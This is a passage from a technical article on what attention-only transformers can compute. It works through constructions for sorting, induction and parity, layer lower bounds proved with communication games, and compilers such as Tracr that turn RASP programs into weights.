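| 20 | 0.1 | −0.1, 19.8, −0.3, 19.6 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5 | −5, −5, −15, −15 | 0.50 |

The head spreads its attention over both b's if p is too small, and the a at position 1 ties with the first b if B is too small.

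The gap γ does not have to grow with the sequence length N. The first position after the winner scores at least γ below it, the second at least 2γ, and so on. The same bounds hold for the positions before the winner, counting from the start of the sequence. Relative to the winner's exponential, all the others therefore add up to less than 2/(e^γ − 1), which is 0.014 for γ = 5 at any N. The bonus B does grow with N, and for γ = 5 and N = 1,000 it is 5,000. If the head copies position numbers rather than one-hot positions, a little weight on a distant position causes a larger error, so B should be larger by about ln N.

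For a gap of 5 at N = 100, the 1/j tie-breaker requires multiplying the scores by 49,500, whereas the linear penalty needs a bonus of only 500. Yang and colleagues also list a linear tie-breaker, −j/n, which is the same as the linear penalty after rescaling.

As in the earlier b-finding head, BOS can stand for "not found" if it scores below every b and above every other token. BOS scores 0 because it gets no bonus and, at position 0, no penalty. Every other token except b scores −γ or less, and raising B to γ(N + 1) ensures that every b scores at least γ.

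The program in the RASP puzzles again uses two layers. It replaces the index of every token that doesn't match with 99, which assumes that sequences are shorter than that, and then takes the minimum of the indices. Replacing an index based on its token requires an MLP. The head above doesn't need one because it penalizes each position regardless of its token and makes B large enough to override the penalty.

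Changing the penalty to a reward makes the head find the last occurrence, which an induction head needs when the current token has appeared several times before. The head finds the first occurrence of the current token if W_Q^T W_K holds B for every pair of identical tokens instead of only for b.

### Whether a token has occurred before

RASP's has_prev function determines, for each position, whether the token there has already appeared. It selects earlier positions with the same token and checks whether there are any. The attention version again needs BOS, which here also makes counting possible.

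Each position attends equally to BOS and to every copy of its own token so far, including itself. If there are k copies, each of these k + 1 positions gets weight 1/(k + 1). The value map writes 1 for BOS and 0 for everything else, so the head outputs 1/(k + 1).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | c | b | d |
| Copies so far, k | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
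| Weight on BOS | ½ | ½ | ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| Seen before? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The head outputs ½ for a new token and at most ⅓ for a repeated one. If the model only has to output the answer, it needs just one layer and no MLP, because it can use a constant a times the head's output as the logit for "new" and a · 5/12 as the logit for "seen before." With real softmax, tokens that don't match also get a little weight. The answer is still correct if (N − 1)·e^(−γ) is below 0.4, which for 1,000 tokens requires a score gap γ of about 7.8.

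If a later layer needs the answer as an exact 0 or 1, an MLP has to convert it. The comparison recipe of Yang and colleagues turns a number into exactly 0 or 1, except in a narrow band around the threshold, where the result is in between. Here, ideal attention never produces a value between ⅓ and ½, so the band can lie there and the same MLP works for every length. Comparing two counts stored as fractions of the length n is harder, because the difference can be as small as 1/n.

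When there is no BOS token, Weiss and colleagues use the first position instead. One head always attends to that position, whether or not it matches, and an MLP calculates the count from its attention weight. A second head in the same layer checks whether the first position matches, and the program adds 1 to the count if it does.

### The first token that occurs only once

In a b a c b d, the first token that occurs only once is c. has_prev does not identify it, because a token that is new when it appears can occur again later. The token at position 1, for example, is always new. The model must count every occurrence of each token before it can choose a position.

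If every position can attend to the whole input, the head that counts copies can run in the first layer. It gives ½ for a token that occurs once and at most ⅓ for any other token. To compute its scores, the second layer multiplies this value by a large B and subtracts p · j to favor early positions. The gap between ½ and ⅓ is 1/6, so B = 6γN is enough. The second layer needs only the order of the counts, so the model doesn't require an MLP to turn the fractions back into whole numbers.

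Under a causal mask this fails, because the first a cannot see the second. But the last position can see everything. In the first layer it attends equally to all n tokens and copies their one-hot vectors, which gives it the share of each token in the input. In the second layer it uses these shares as its query:

```
s_j  =  −B · (share of the token at j)  −  p · j
```

The product of the shares and the one-hot token at position j picks out that token's share, so the score is bilinear. With n = 6, p = 5 and B = 180, the scores for a b a c b d are −65, −70, −75, −50, −85 and −60, so c has the highest. This version also takes two layers and no MLP, but the shares for counts of 1 and 2 now differ by only 1/n, so B has to be γn². For 100 tokens and γ = 5, B is 50,000, compared with 3,000 for the version without a mask.

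If no token occurs exactly once, the head picks the earliest of the least frequent tokens, so the model would need a further check to detect this case. RASP has no ready-made program for this task, but its functions for counting and for finding the first index can be combined into a three-layer program. Softmax's graded scores reduce this to two layers.

| Task | Answer for a b a c b d | Layers with softmax attention |
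|---|---|---|
| Where does b first occur? | position 2 | 1 |
| Has the current token occurred before? | no, no, yes, no, yes, no | 1 |
| Which token is the first to occur only once? | c | 2 |

None of these needs an MLP if the answer goes straight to the output.

### Sorting one token at a time

A language model can write the sorted list after the input, one token at a time. For the input 7, 5, 12, 3 and a separator token SEP, it should output 3 at SEP. The 3 then becomes part of the input, and the model outputs 5 at the 3, then 7, then 12. At every step, the model finds the smallest number larger than the current one. One head can do this if all the numbers are different.

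The sorting head adds a filter to the minimum head. For the current token t, a number v gets the score −b·v if v is larger than t and a very low score otherwise. When the current token is SEP, every number v gets −b·v. W_Q^T W_K can hold this table of scores because the tokens are one-hot. If the embedding held only the number and a constant, the score for a given t would be linear in v, so the head could only favor the largest or smallest number in the list.

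With b = 5 and a vocabulary of 0 to 15, a permitted number scores at least −75. Blocked numbers can get −85 and SEP −80, so that the model outputs SEP when no larger number is left.

| Current token | Score of 7 | Score of 5 | Score of 12 | Score of 3 | Score of SEP | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | −35 | −25 | −60 | −15 | −80 | 3 |
| 3 | −35 | −25 | −60 | −85 | −80 | 5 |
| 5 | −35 | −85 | −60 | −85 | −80 | 7 |
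| 7 | −85 | −85 | −60 | −85 | −80 | 12 |
| 12 | −85 | −85 | −85 | −85 | −80 | SEP |

The head can also attend to the numbers the model has already written, but none of them is larger than the current one, so the filter blocks them. At the last step the context contains eight blocked numbers, and SEP still gets a weight of 0.95. The value map copies the token the head attends to, and the unembedding turns it into the answer.

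Qi and Zhong reverse-engineered small sorting models at a bootcamp in 2023 and found this rule in a trained one-layer model. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* describes a similar rule.

The rule fails when numbers repeat. For 5, 3, 5 the model outputs 3 and 5, then finds nothing larger and stops, so it omits the second 5. Allowing equal numbers doesn't help, because the head could then attend to the current 5 forever. The current token alone doesn't determine how many copies the model still has to write.

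The position can show this if the length n is known. Qi and Zhong suggest a refinement in which the model compares the number of elements larger than t with the number of places left to fill. If there are at least as many larger elements as places, the model writes the smallest larger element. Otherwise it writes t again. After the 3 in the example, two elements are larger and two places are left, so the model writes 5. Then no element is larger and one place is left, so it writes 5 again. This requires counting as well as finding a minimum.

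### Sorting all positions at once

If the model must instead output the whole sorted list in one pass, with the i-th smallest number at position i, it cannot use its previous output. Weiss and colleagues have each position count the numbers smaller than its own, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then move each number to its place. An attention head can compare all pairs of numbers at once, so two layers are enough in RASP for a list of any length. Every position has to attend to the whole list, so the model cannot use a causal mask.

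In the first layer, each position attends equally to BOS and to each smaller number. The scores again come from a table over pairs of tokens. If s numbers are smaller, the weight on BOS is 1/(s + 1).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Smaller numbers, s | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight on BOS | ⅓ | ½ | ¼ | 1 |
| Target position, s + 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Sorted output | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

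Softmax therefore gives a weight equal to the reciprocal of the count. With BOS at position 0, the reciprocal of this weight is exactly the target position. Linear maps cannot compute a reciprocal, so this step needs an MLP. Only N different weights can occur, and a piecewise-linear function can match the reciprocal at all of them, so an MLP with about N hidden units gives exact results. For target positions near N, however, the function has a slope of about −N², so the MLP magnifies the error if a head puts even a little weight on the wrong positions.

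The second layer is an index lookup with the roles reversed, because output position i must attend to the key whose computed target r equals i. The quadratic score 2ir − r² still works if the MLP also provides r².

Sorting does not strictly need the reciprocal, however. Suppose the numbers are distinct and the first layer has a second head, identical except that BOS has a score higher by ln 2. BOS then counts double, and its weight is 2/(s + 2), or 2/(r + 1). The keys of the second layer now have both 1/r and 1/(r + 1), and output position i can use the score

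```
s_ir  =  (i + 1.5) / (r + 1)  −  (i − 0.5) / r
```

When r increases by 1, this score changes by (2i − 2r − 1) / (r(r + 1)(r + 2)). The change is positive when r < i and negative when r ≥ i, so the score peaks at r = i. At output position 2, for example, the targets 1 to 4 score 0.25, 0.417, 0.375 and 0.325, so the head fetches the 5. The score is linear in i and in the two fractions, so an attention-only transformer can sort distinct numbers in two layers without layer normalization.

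This construction requires high precision, because near the end of a list of 100 numbers the gap is as tiny as in the two-layer running sum. The first layer's fractions must also be accurate enough not to disturb it. With an MLP, the gap in the lookup is 1. Layer normalization offers another way. The weights on BOS and on the smaller numbers have the ratio 1 to s, so a vector that holds both can encode s in the same scale-free way as a running sum.

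Duplicates are a problem here too. In the list 5, 3, 5, each 5 has one smaller number, so both get target position 2 and no number gets position 3. RASP fixes this by also counting equal numbers at earlier positions. The second 5 then gets position 3, and no two numbers share a target.

In RASP, this comparison is a single test, "smaller, or equal and earlier." One softmax head cannot apply it if the embedding just adds a token part and a position part. For a given query, each score is then the sum of a term for the attended token and a term for the attended position. Smaller numbers must get equal weight wherever they are, so the position term has to be the same everywhere. Earlier and later copies of a number then get the same score.

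Two heads can share the work. One counts smaller numbers, as before, and the other counts earlier copies of the same number. The second head gives one bonus for an equal token and another for an earlier position, and gives BOS the sum of both, so only earlier copies tie with BOS. If the heads put weights w and w′ on BOS, the target position is 1/w + 1/w′ − 1. For 5, 3, 5, this gives positions 2, 1 and 3. An MLP has to calculate the position, because the score above for distinct numbers handles only one count.

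### Sorting repeated numbers in one layer

A model with a limited vocabulary can avoid both the reciprocal and the ties. Qi and Zhong read a rule from the weights of another trained model that finds the number at any place in the sorted list directly. For the list a_1, …, a_n and place r, the logit of each possible answer x is proportional to

```
f_r(x)  =  Σ_j min(0, a_j − x)  +  (r − ½) · x
```

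Moving from x to x + 1 changes this by r − ½ minus the number of elements that are at most x. The function therefore rises as long as fewer than r elements are at most x, and falls after that, so its peak is the r-th smallest element. Duplicates simply count several times. For 5, 3, 5 the values are:

| Place r | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 3 |
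| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 10 | 5 |

One head can compute this. It gives all the numbers the score 0 and BOS the score ln(r − ½), which depends only on the output position. The value map and unembedding together hold a table in which the number a adds min(0, a − x) to the logit of x, while BOS adds x. Softmax divides every logit by n + r − ½, which doesn't change their order. A linear model can include the minimum in the formula because it is an entry in a table over pairs of tokens. The attention pattern doesn't depend on the numbers' values, so a researcher who looked only at attention would see no sign of sorting.

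This one-layer model needs neither an MLP nor layer normalization. It also works under a causal mask if the model writes its output after the input. Weiss and colleagues describe a related shortcut, a bucket sort, in which one head counts how often each token occurs and each position then computes its output. Sorting by counting and moving takes two layers, but a small vocabulary allows a shallower method.

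But the one-layer model only produces logits and doesn't move anything, so it can't sort one list by the values in another. The program of Weiss and colleagues can, and they use it to list tokens from most to least frequent, so that a b b c c d d d becomes d b c a. This takes three layers. The first counts each token and marks repeats with has_prev, the second ranks the tokens by count, with repeats at the end, and the third moves each token to its place.

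## How many layers are provably needed, and what the missing MLP costs

A construction shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but a shallower one may exist. For example, finding a minimum takes two layers in RASP but only one with softmax attention. To prove that fewer layers are not enough, you have to rule out every possible choice of weights.

A task that involves tokens at other positions needs at least one attention layer, because without attention the output at a position depends only on the token there. The one-layer constructions for the shift, the running mean and the minimum therefore use as few layers as possible. Proving that a task needs two layers is much harder. The standard example of such a task is induction.

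### Why one small layer cannot do induction

Induction means finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. After a b c a d a, the answer is d.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can solve this task only if it is very large. The proof starts from a two-player game. Alice has k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so her message must contain at least k bits. If it were shorter, two different bit strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them whenever i is a position where they differ.

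Alice and Bob can turn the game into an induction task. Suppose Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third. Alice puts her bits in the even places. Bob fills the odd places with 0, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and ends the sequence with another question mark.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | fixed |
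| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

Induction at place 9 gives 1, which is the third bit. If Bob could compute the transformer's output there, he would win the game.

A head's output is a sum of vectors weighted by exponentials, divided by the sum of those exponentials. Both sums split into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. The query comes from the final question mark, which Alice knows, so she can compute her part of each sum without Bob. For each head, she sends him her weighted average, which has m numbers if the embedding has m dimensions, and the logarithm of her total weight. With h heads and p bits of precision, her message has at most a constant times hmp bits. It must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n.

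The bound from Sanford and colleagues allows any function of a single position before and after the attention, so adding an MLP or layer normalization doesn't avoid it. A wide enough model can avoid the bound. With about n coordinates, a head can attend equally to all positions and copy the tokens into separate coordinates for each token. The last position then holds the whole input, and a large enough MLP can look up the answer.

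The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow while the layer stays the same size, and it excludes little at ordinary lengths. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has hmp = 147,456, so the theorem does not rule out induction on a few thousand tokens.

### Induction in two layers

The first layer is the previous-token head. In the second layer, the query is the current token, and the key at each position is the preceding token, which the first layer wrote there. A match adds 30 to the attention score, and each position adds 5 times its number, so the latest match scores highest. For sequences of up to six tokens, BOS gets a fixed score of 35.

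| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | a | b | c | a | d | a |
| Preceding token, from layer 1 | BOS | BOS | a | b | c | a | d |
| Score from position 6 in layer 2 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 55 | 30 |

Position 5 has the highest score, by a margin of 15, and the value map copies its token, d. If the current token is new, BOS has the highest score instead. The construction has one head in each layer and no MLP or layer normalization.

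In a one-layer model, a head can score position 5 only by its token d and its number 5, and neither shows that an a came before it. Alice's strategy also stops working after the first layer, because the vectors at her positions then contain information about tokens that Bob chose, so she can no longer compute her part alone.

The one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than the two-layer one. According to Sanford and colleagues, two layers need a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about log n bits of precision. For a million tokens, ignoring constant factors, hmp must be about a million with one layer but only about 20 with two.

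### Other tasks that defeat one small layer

The same game gives a bound for finding the first token that occurs only once. Alice writes token j at place j if her j-th bit is 1, and a filler otherwise. Bob then writes every token except i twice, adds two fillers, and ends with a token z that appears nowhere else. The first token that occurs only once is i if Alice's i-th bit is 1, and z if it is 0. One layer therefore again needs hmp to grow in proportion to n, provided the vocabulary grows with n. Two layers without a mask can stay small, because they can store tokens as numbers and compare them with the quadratic score.

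The argument for sorting the whole list in one pass is similar. Let Alice's j-th number be 2j or 2j + 1, depending on her j-th bit. Bob can put any of Alice's numbers in the middle of the sorted list by adding very small and very large numbers. The one-layer sort is consistent with this because it uses one-hot tokens, which need at least as many dimensions as there are possible numbers.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies this kind of argument to depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as it goes before turning back. To choose the next node in a graph with N nodes, a single layer must move on the order of N² bits to the output position. With two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough. Yang and colleagues cite a similar one-layer bound for recognizing correctly nested brackets.

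### Chains of lookups

In k-hop induction, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it, then repeats this from there, for k hops in total. With one hop per layer, this takes k + 1 layers, including one for the previous-token head.

Doubling the number of hops with each layer is faster than following them one at a time. After two layers, every position can hold the position number that its first hop leads to. In the third layer, each position attends to that target and copies the target's own pointer, which leads two hops away from the original position. The fourth layer gives four hops and the fifth gives eight, so eight hops take five layers instead of nine. This works under a causal mask because every hop leads backward, and it doesn't need an MLP because each step is an index lookup.

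Sanford and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of log k layers, but it depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing, which says that many machines with limited memory can't quickly tell one long cycle from two shorter ones.

Some proofs about function composition don't depend on a conjecture. In this task, the prompt contains the tables of several functions, and the model has to apply them one after another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers two functions and three players. Faye has f, Grace has g, and Xavier has x and has to find f(g(x)). Faye doesn't know which entry of her table Xavier will need, so a short message from her is not enough.

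The main result for more than one layer is in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). In the proof, each player holds a different part of the prompt, and each layer is a round of messages. The proof shows, one layer at a time, that some inputs with different answers have still produced the same messages so far. According to *Indexing* (2026), the result is that a transformer with a causal mask needs k layers for a variation of k-fold composition, if its parameters and precision grow more slowly than any power of n. Without a mask, the same task takes only about log k layers.

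A causal mask can make this difference when part of what determines each lookup comes at the end of the prompt. The mask stops the table entries from attending to that part, so they can't combine two steps into one in advance.

The inputs in these proofs can be very long. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the proof to models that also contain linear attention, which has no softmax and needs less computation. Its hard prompts for L steps have length at most (Hdp)^(4·16^L), where Hdp is heads times dimension times precision. For L = 2 the exponent is 1,024. The theorem therefore guarantees a failure at some length within that bound, but it doesn't guarantee one at a length a computer could process.

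Beyond this, little is known:

- For transformers with several layers and unlimited precision, *Indexing* lists lower bounds as an open problem, even with a mask. It proves such bounds only for other architectures, such as recurrent networks.
- Without a mask, a lower bound would also settle hard questions about circuits of constant depth, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, say that this would be a technical breakthrough.
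- The one-layer game can't simply be extended. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) notes that small two-layer transformers can check whether two halves of an input are identical, which Alice and Bob can't do with a short exchange.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) has a result specifically for attention-only models. Under an additional assumption about the model, two layers with one head each can't represent induction that has to match the last k tokens, instead of only the last one, when k ≥ 4.

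### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. The game with Alice and Bob doesn't help here, because Alice only has to send one bit, the parity of her part. Kozachinskiy's *A completely uniform transformer for parity* still listed the one-layer case as open in January 2025.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length, even with an MLP and unlimited precision. They count how many single-bit changes alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity this average is n, the input length, because every change alters the answer. For a one-layer transformer it is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds because, once the last bit is fixed, each head outputs a ratio of two linear functions of the other bits.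 The answer then depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree, and changing one bit rarely changes whether they hold.

A single layer can still compute parity if the number of heads grows with the input. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) found in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that one attention-only layer without layer normalization needs exactly m heads to compute the parity of m bits, regardless of its width or precision.

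The case of one head and two bits shows why. The model compares the logits for "even" and "odd." Their difference is a fraction with a positive denominator, so only the numerator S matters. S is the sum of a constant, a term that depends on the first bit and a term that depends on the second. It follows that

```
S(0,0) + S(1,1)  =  S(0,1) + S(1,0)
```

For parity, the left side would have to be at least 0 and the right side negative, which is impossible. With k heads, multiplying the difference by the common denominator gives a sum of products of k factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so with k + 1 bits there is always at least one bit that a given product does not depend on, and the same cancellation occurs.

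Two heads are enough for two bits. Let c be the number of 1s. In the first head, BOS and every 1 have the same score and every 0 has a very low score, so the weight on BOS is w₁ = 1/(c + 1). In the second head, BOS gets twice the weight of each 1, so its weight is w₂ = 2/(c + 2). The difference between the logits can then be 4 + 15w₁ − 17.5w₂.

| Input | c | w₁ | w₂ | "Even" minus "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
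| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | ½ | ⅔ | −0.17 |
| 11 | 2 | ⅓ | ½ | 0.25 |

Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, asked how far processing after the attention could reduce the number of heads. If a rational function of degree p follows h heads, then hp must be at least n/4. Hsu gives a similar bound for a fixed-depth ReLU network after the attention, which GPT 5.5 derived and wrote up. In that case, h · width^depth must grow almost in proportion to n, unless the margin between the two answers becomes extremely small. With one head and a network of depth 2, the bound therefore requires a width of only about √n.

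Two layers with one head each are enough to compute parity. In the two-layer running sum, the second head attends to the position whose number equals the sum. If position j stores (−1)^j and the head copies this sign, the output is +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. When the position embedding contains j and j², the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 after a BOS token give scores of 0, 1, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.6 for positions 0 to 4, so the head attends to position 3 and copies −1. The score gap is only 1/(n + 1), so with softmax the weights must grow with the maximum length to single out the right position.

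Much of the work on parity tries to find one set of weights for all lengths. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compare the constructions:

| Construction | Layers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak (2022) | 2 | Softmax; position embedding i/n, which changes with the input length |
| Yang and colleagues (2025) | 2 | Hard attention; causal mask; layer normalization without the stabilizing constant |
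| Kozachinskiy (2025) | 3 | Fixed position embedding with no bound on its growth; no mask; no layer normalization |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) | 4 | Softmax; position embedding that grows polynomially; with or without a causal mask; no layer normalization |

The four-layer version also makes the head attend to the position whose number equals the count. This works only if the count is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of n, so an MLP first splits the input into interleaved strings that each contain few 1s. The next three layers compute the parities of these strings in parallel, and a final MLP combines them.

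These results also depend on precision and on how heads break ties. Hahn (2020) showed that no fixed number of layers can compute parity when several positions tie and the head must choose one. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) considers attention models that store every number with a fixed number of bits. If their depth is fixed and their width grows only logarithmically, they must first write out a number of intermediate tokens that grows at least as a power of the input length.

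### How a head can replace a neuron

Several constructions in the previous sections needed an MLP to choose between two values, round a number or take a reciprocal. Attention can do these things too, but it needs extra heads. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows that one head with internal dimension 1 can implement one MLP neuron.

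A neuron takes a weighted sum x of the coordinates at its position, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result times a fixed vector u to the residual stream. Huben and Morris use the function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They add one extra token, the bias token, with a 1 in a new coordinate and 0 everywhere else. A special mask lets each position attend only to itself and to the bias token. The head then computes:

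```
score for the position itself    0
score for the bias token         −x
weight on the position itself    1 / (1 + e^(−x))  =  σ(x)
value at the position itself     x · u
value at the bias token          0
output                           σ(x) · x · u  =  SiLU(x) · u
```

For x = 2, the position's attention weight on itself is 0.881 and the head writes 1.76u. For x = −2, the weight is 0.119 and the head writes −0.24u. The head is nonlinear in x because x appears in both the score and the value, and the head multiplies the softmax of the score by the value.

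Other common activation functions are close to a rescaled SiLU. GELU differs from SiLU(1.702x)/1.702 by at most about 0.02. ReLU differs from SiLU(kx)/k by at most 0.28/k, so increasing k makes the error arbitrarily small.

An MLP with ℓ neurons becomes ℓ heads in one attention layer. A model that alternates attention and MLPs therefore has twice as many attention layers after conversion, and any layer normalization stays where it was. The conversion also needs the residual stream to carry the bias token's 1 from layer to layer.

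One can write a special mask into W_Q and W_K instead of applying it separately. Huben and Morris add one-hot position coordinates and raise the score of every permitted pair by a large number Ω. They calculate that Ω = 1.6 billion is enough for GPT-2. (They use 8 as the bound on the size of W_Q W_K^T, although they had just derived 64, which would give about 13 billion.) In 32-bit floating point, numbers near 1.6 billion are 128 apart, so adding Ω would erase the difference between the scores 0 and −x. Subtracting Ω from the scores of forbidden pairs instead avoids this problem and gives the same attention weights in exact arithmetic.

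### Whether this makes MLPs readable

Huben and Morris hope that researchers can apply the methods of Elhage and colleagues to ordinary models after converting the MLPs to heads. Their conversion is exact for SiLU and requires no training.

Huben and Morris acknowledge that scale is the main obstacle to converting MLPs into attention heads. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and converting its MLP would add 49,152 more. They note that GPT-3's MLP layers have only twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but would need about 500 times as many heads. For two converted MLPs of this size, the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues would have 2.4 billion paths through pairs of heads.

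Even a single converted head does little to explain what the original neuron does. An attention pattern is normally informative because it shows which earlier tokens a head uses. Here each position attends only to itself and the bias token, and the weight is σ(x), which a researcher could have calculated from the neuron's input. The value map is just the neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weights.

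Leaving out MLPs limits a model's efficiency more than what it can compute. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) shows that two layers of attention can approximate continuous functions on a bounded domain. For functions of n bits, Rajaraman and colleagues show that a single attention-only layer can compute any of them with at most 2^n heads. Each head checks whether a particular set of bits are all 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Almost all such functions need at least on the order of 2^n/n² heads, whatever the width and precision. Nobody has yet named a specific function that needs exponentially many, and parity needs only n. It is also unknown whether a few more layers could save exponentially many heads on some specific function.

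### The layer counts

The table compares the constructions with the lower bounds. None of the constructions uses an MLP or layer normalization. A lower bound of 1 is trivial, so a one-layer construction may exist where the second column has a 2 and the third has a 1. The other bounds apply to a layer whose size hmp grows more slowly than the sequence length n, and they hold even if the layer includes an MLP.

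| Algorithm | Layers that suffice | Layers proved necessary | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 1 | Causal mask; BOS where there is no target |
| Running mean | 1 | 1 | Causal mask; exact at any length |
| Running sum, as a number | 1 | 1 | Causal mask; weights depend on the maximum length |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | Scores grow with the logarithm of the length |
| First occurrence of a given token | 1 | 1 | Bonus for a match grows with the maximum length |
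| Whether the current token has occurred before | 1 | 1 | Causal mask; BOS; answer goes straight to the output |
| First token that occurs only once | 2 | 2, if hmp grows more slowly than n | The bound needs a vocabulary that grows with n |
| Sorting one token at a time | 1 | 1 | Causal mask; distinct numbers; one-hot tokens |
| Sorting all positions at once, answer only in the logits | 1 | 1 | One-hot tokens; repeated numbers allowed |
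| Sorting all positions at once by moving the numbers | 2 | 1 | No mask; distinct numbers; one-hot tokens |
| Induction | 2 | 2, if hmp grows more slowly than n | Causal mask; the bound already holds with three different tokens |

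## Compilers that turn programs into transformer weights

Writing every matrix by hand gets tedious after a few heads. With a compiler, a person writes only a short program, and the compiler works out the weights. The result is a compiled model, which runs the algorithm written in the program. Every compiler described here puts some of the computation in MLPs, so none produces an attention-only transformer.

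### RASP gives an architecture without weights

Tracr, the first of these compilers, takes programs in RASP, the language behind the select and aggregate notation. Besides those two operations, Weiss and colleagues give the programmer the sequences `tokens` and `indices`, elementwise operations such as arithmetic and if-else choices, and `selector_width`, which counts how many keys each query selects. A histogram, which gives every position the number of times its token occurs, takes a single line:

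```
hist = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
```

For the word "hello" the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The RASP software counts the layers and heads that a program needs, and Weiss and colleagues report these sizes:

| Task | Layers | Most heads in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 1 |
| Histogram, with BOS | 1 | 1 |
| Histogram, without BOS | 1 | 2 |
| Double histogram, with BOS | 2 | 2 |
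| Sorting, with BOS | 2 | 1 |
| Listing tokens by frequency, with BOS | 3 | 2 |

The double histogram counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. Transformers of these sizes mostly learned the tasks when Weiss and colleagues trained them, but RASP itself produces no weights. A program may use almost any elementwise operation, and someone still has to find an MLP that computes it. RASP also doesn't specify how wide the residual stream must be.

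### How Tracr compiles a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, filled this gap with a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers without layer normalization. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

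Tracr first builds a graph with an arrow from each operation to every operation that uses its result. It then works out which values each variable can take. Here `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can be 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or 1. The programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance, which keeps these lists finite but means the compiled model works only up to that length.

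A categorical variable gets a one-hot vector with one coordinate for each possible value, while a numerical variable gets a single coordinate that holds the number. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical.

Tracr then translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP that reads the token coordinates and writes 1 or 0. The select becomes a table of attention scores, W_Q^T W_K, with a 1 for every pair of positions that passes the test and a 0 for the rest. Tracr adds a score of ½ for BOS and multiplies all the scores by 100. At the third token of x a c x, the first three tokens score 100, BOS scores 50 and the fourth token scores 0. The first three tokens get a weight of ⅓ each, and BOS gets less than 10⁻²². If a select picks nothing, BOS has the highest score and gets almost all the attention, which stands in for RASP's default value.

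The aggregate becomes a value map that copies `is_x` into the coordinate for `frac_prevs`.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the attention head | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Tracr then assigns the parts to layers. Each operation has to come after everything it depends on, so Tracr finds the longest path to it through the graph. It then merges parts that can run in parallel. Lindner and colleagues note that this always produces a correct model, but sometimes one with more layers than necessary. In the example, the MLP must run before the head. Tracr's transformers always begin with attention, so the model has two layers, and its first attention sublayer and last MLP do nothing.

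Each variable keeps its own coordinates through the whole model, even after its last use. The example has 14 coordinates: 12 for the input (tokens, positions, BOS and a constant 1), one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues compressed them to six by training a projection. Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language, Craft, that labels every coordinate with its meaning, such as `tokens:x`. The last step splits the score tables and value maps into W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.

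A person could write a smaller model. The coordinate `tokens:x` already contains the same number as `is_x`, so a value map can read it directly, and the running-mean head then computes the fraction in one attention layer with no MLP. Tracr uses an MLP here only because it compiles every elementwise operation into one. An MLP in a compiled model is therefore not evidence that the task requires one.

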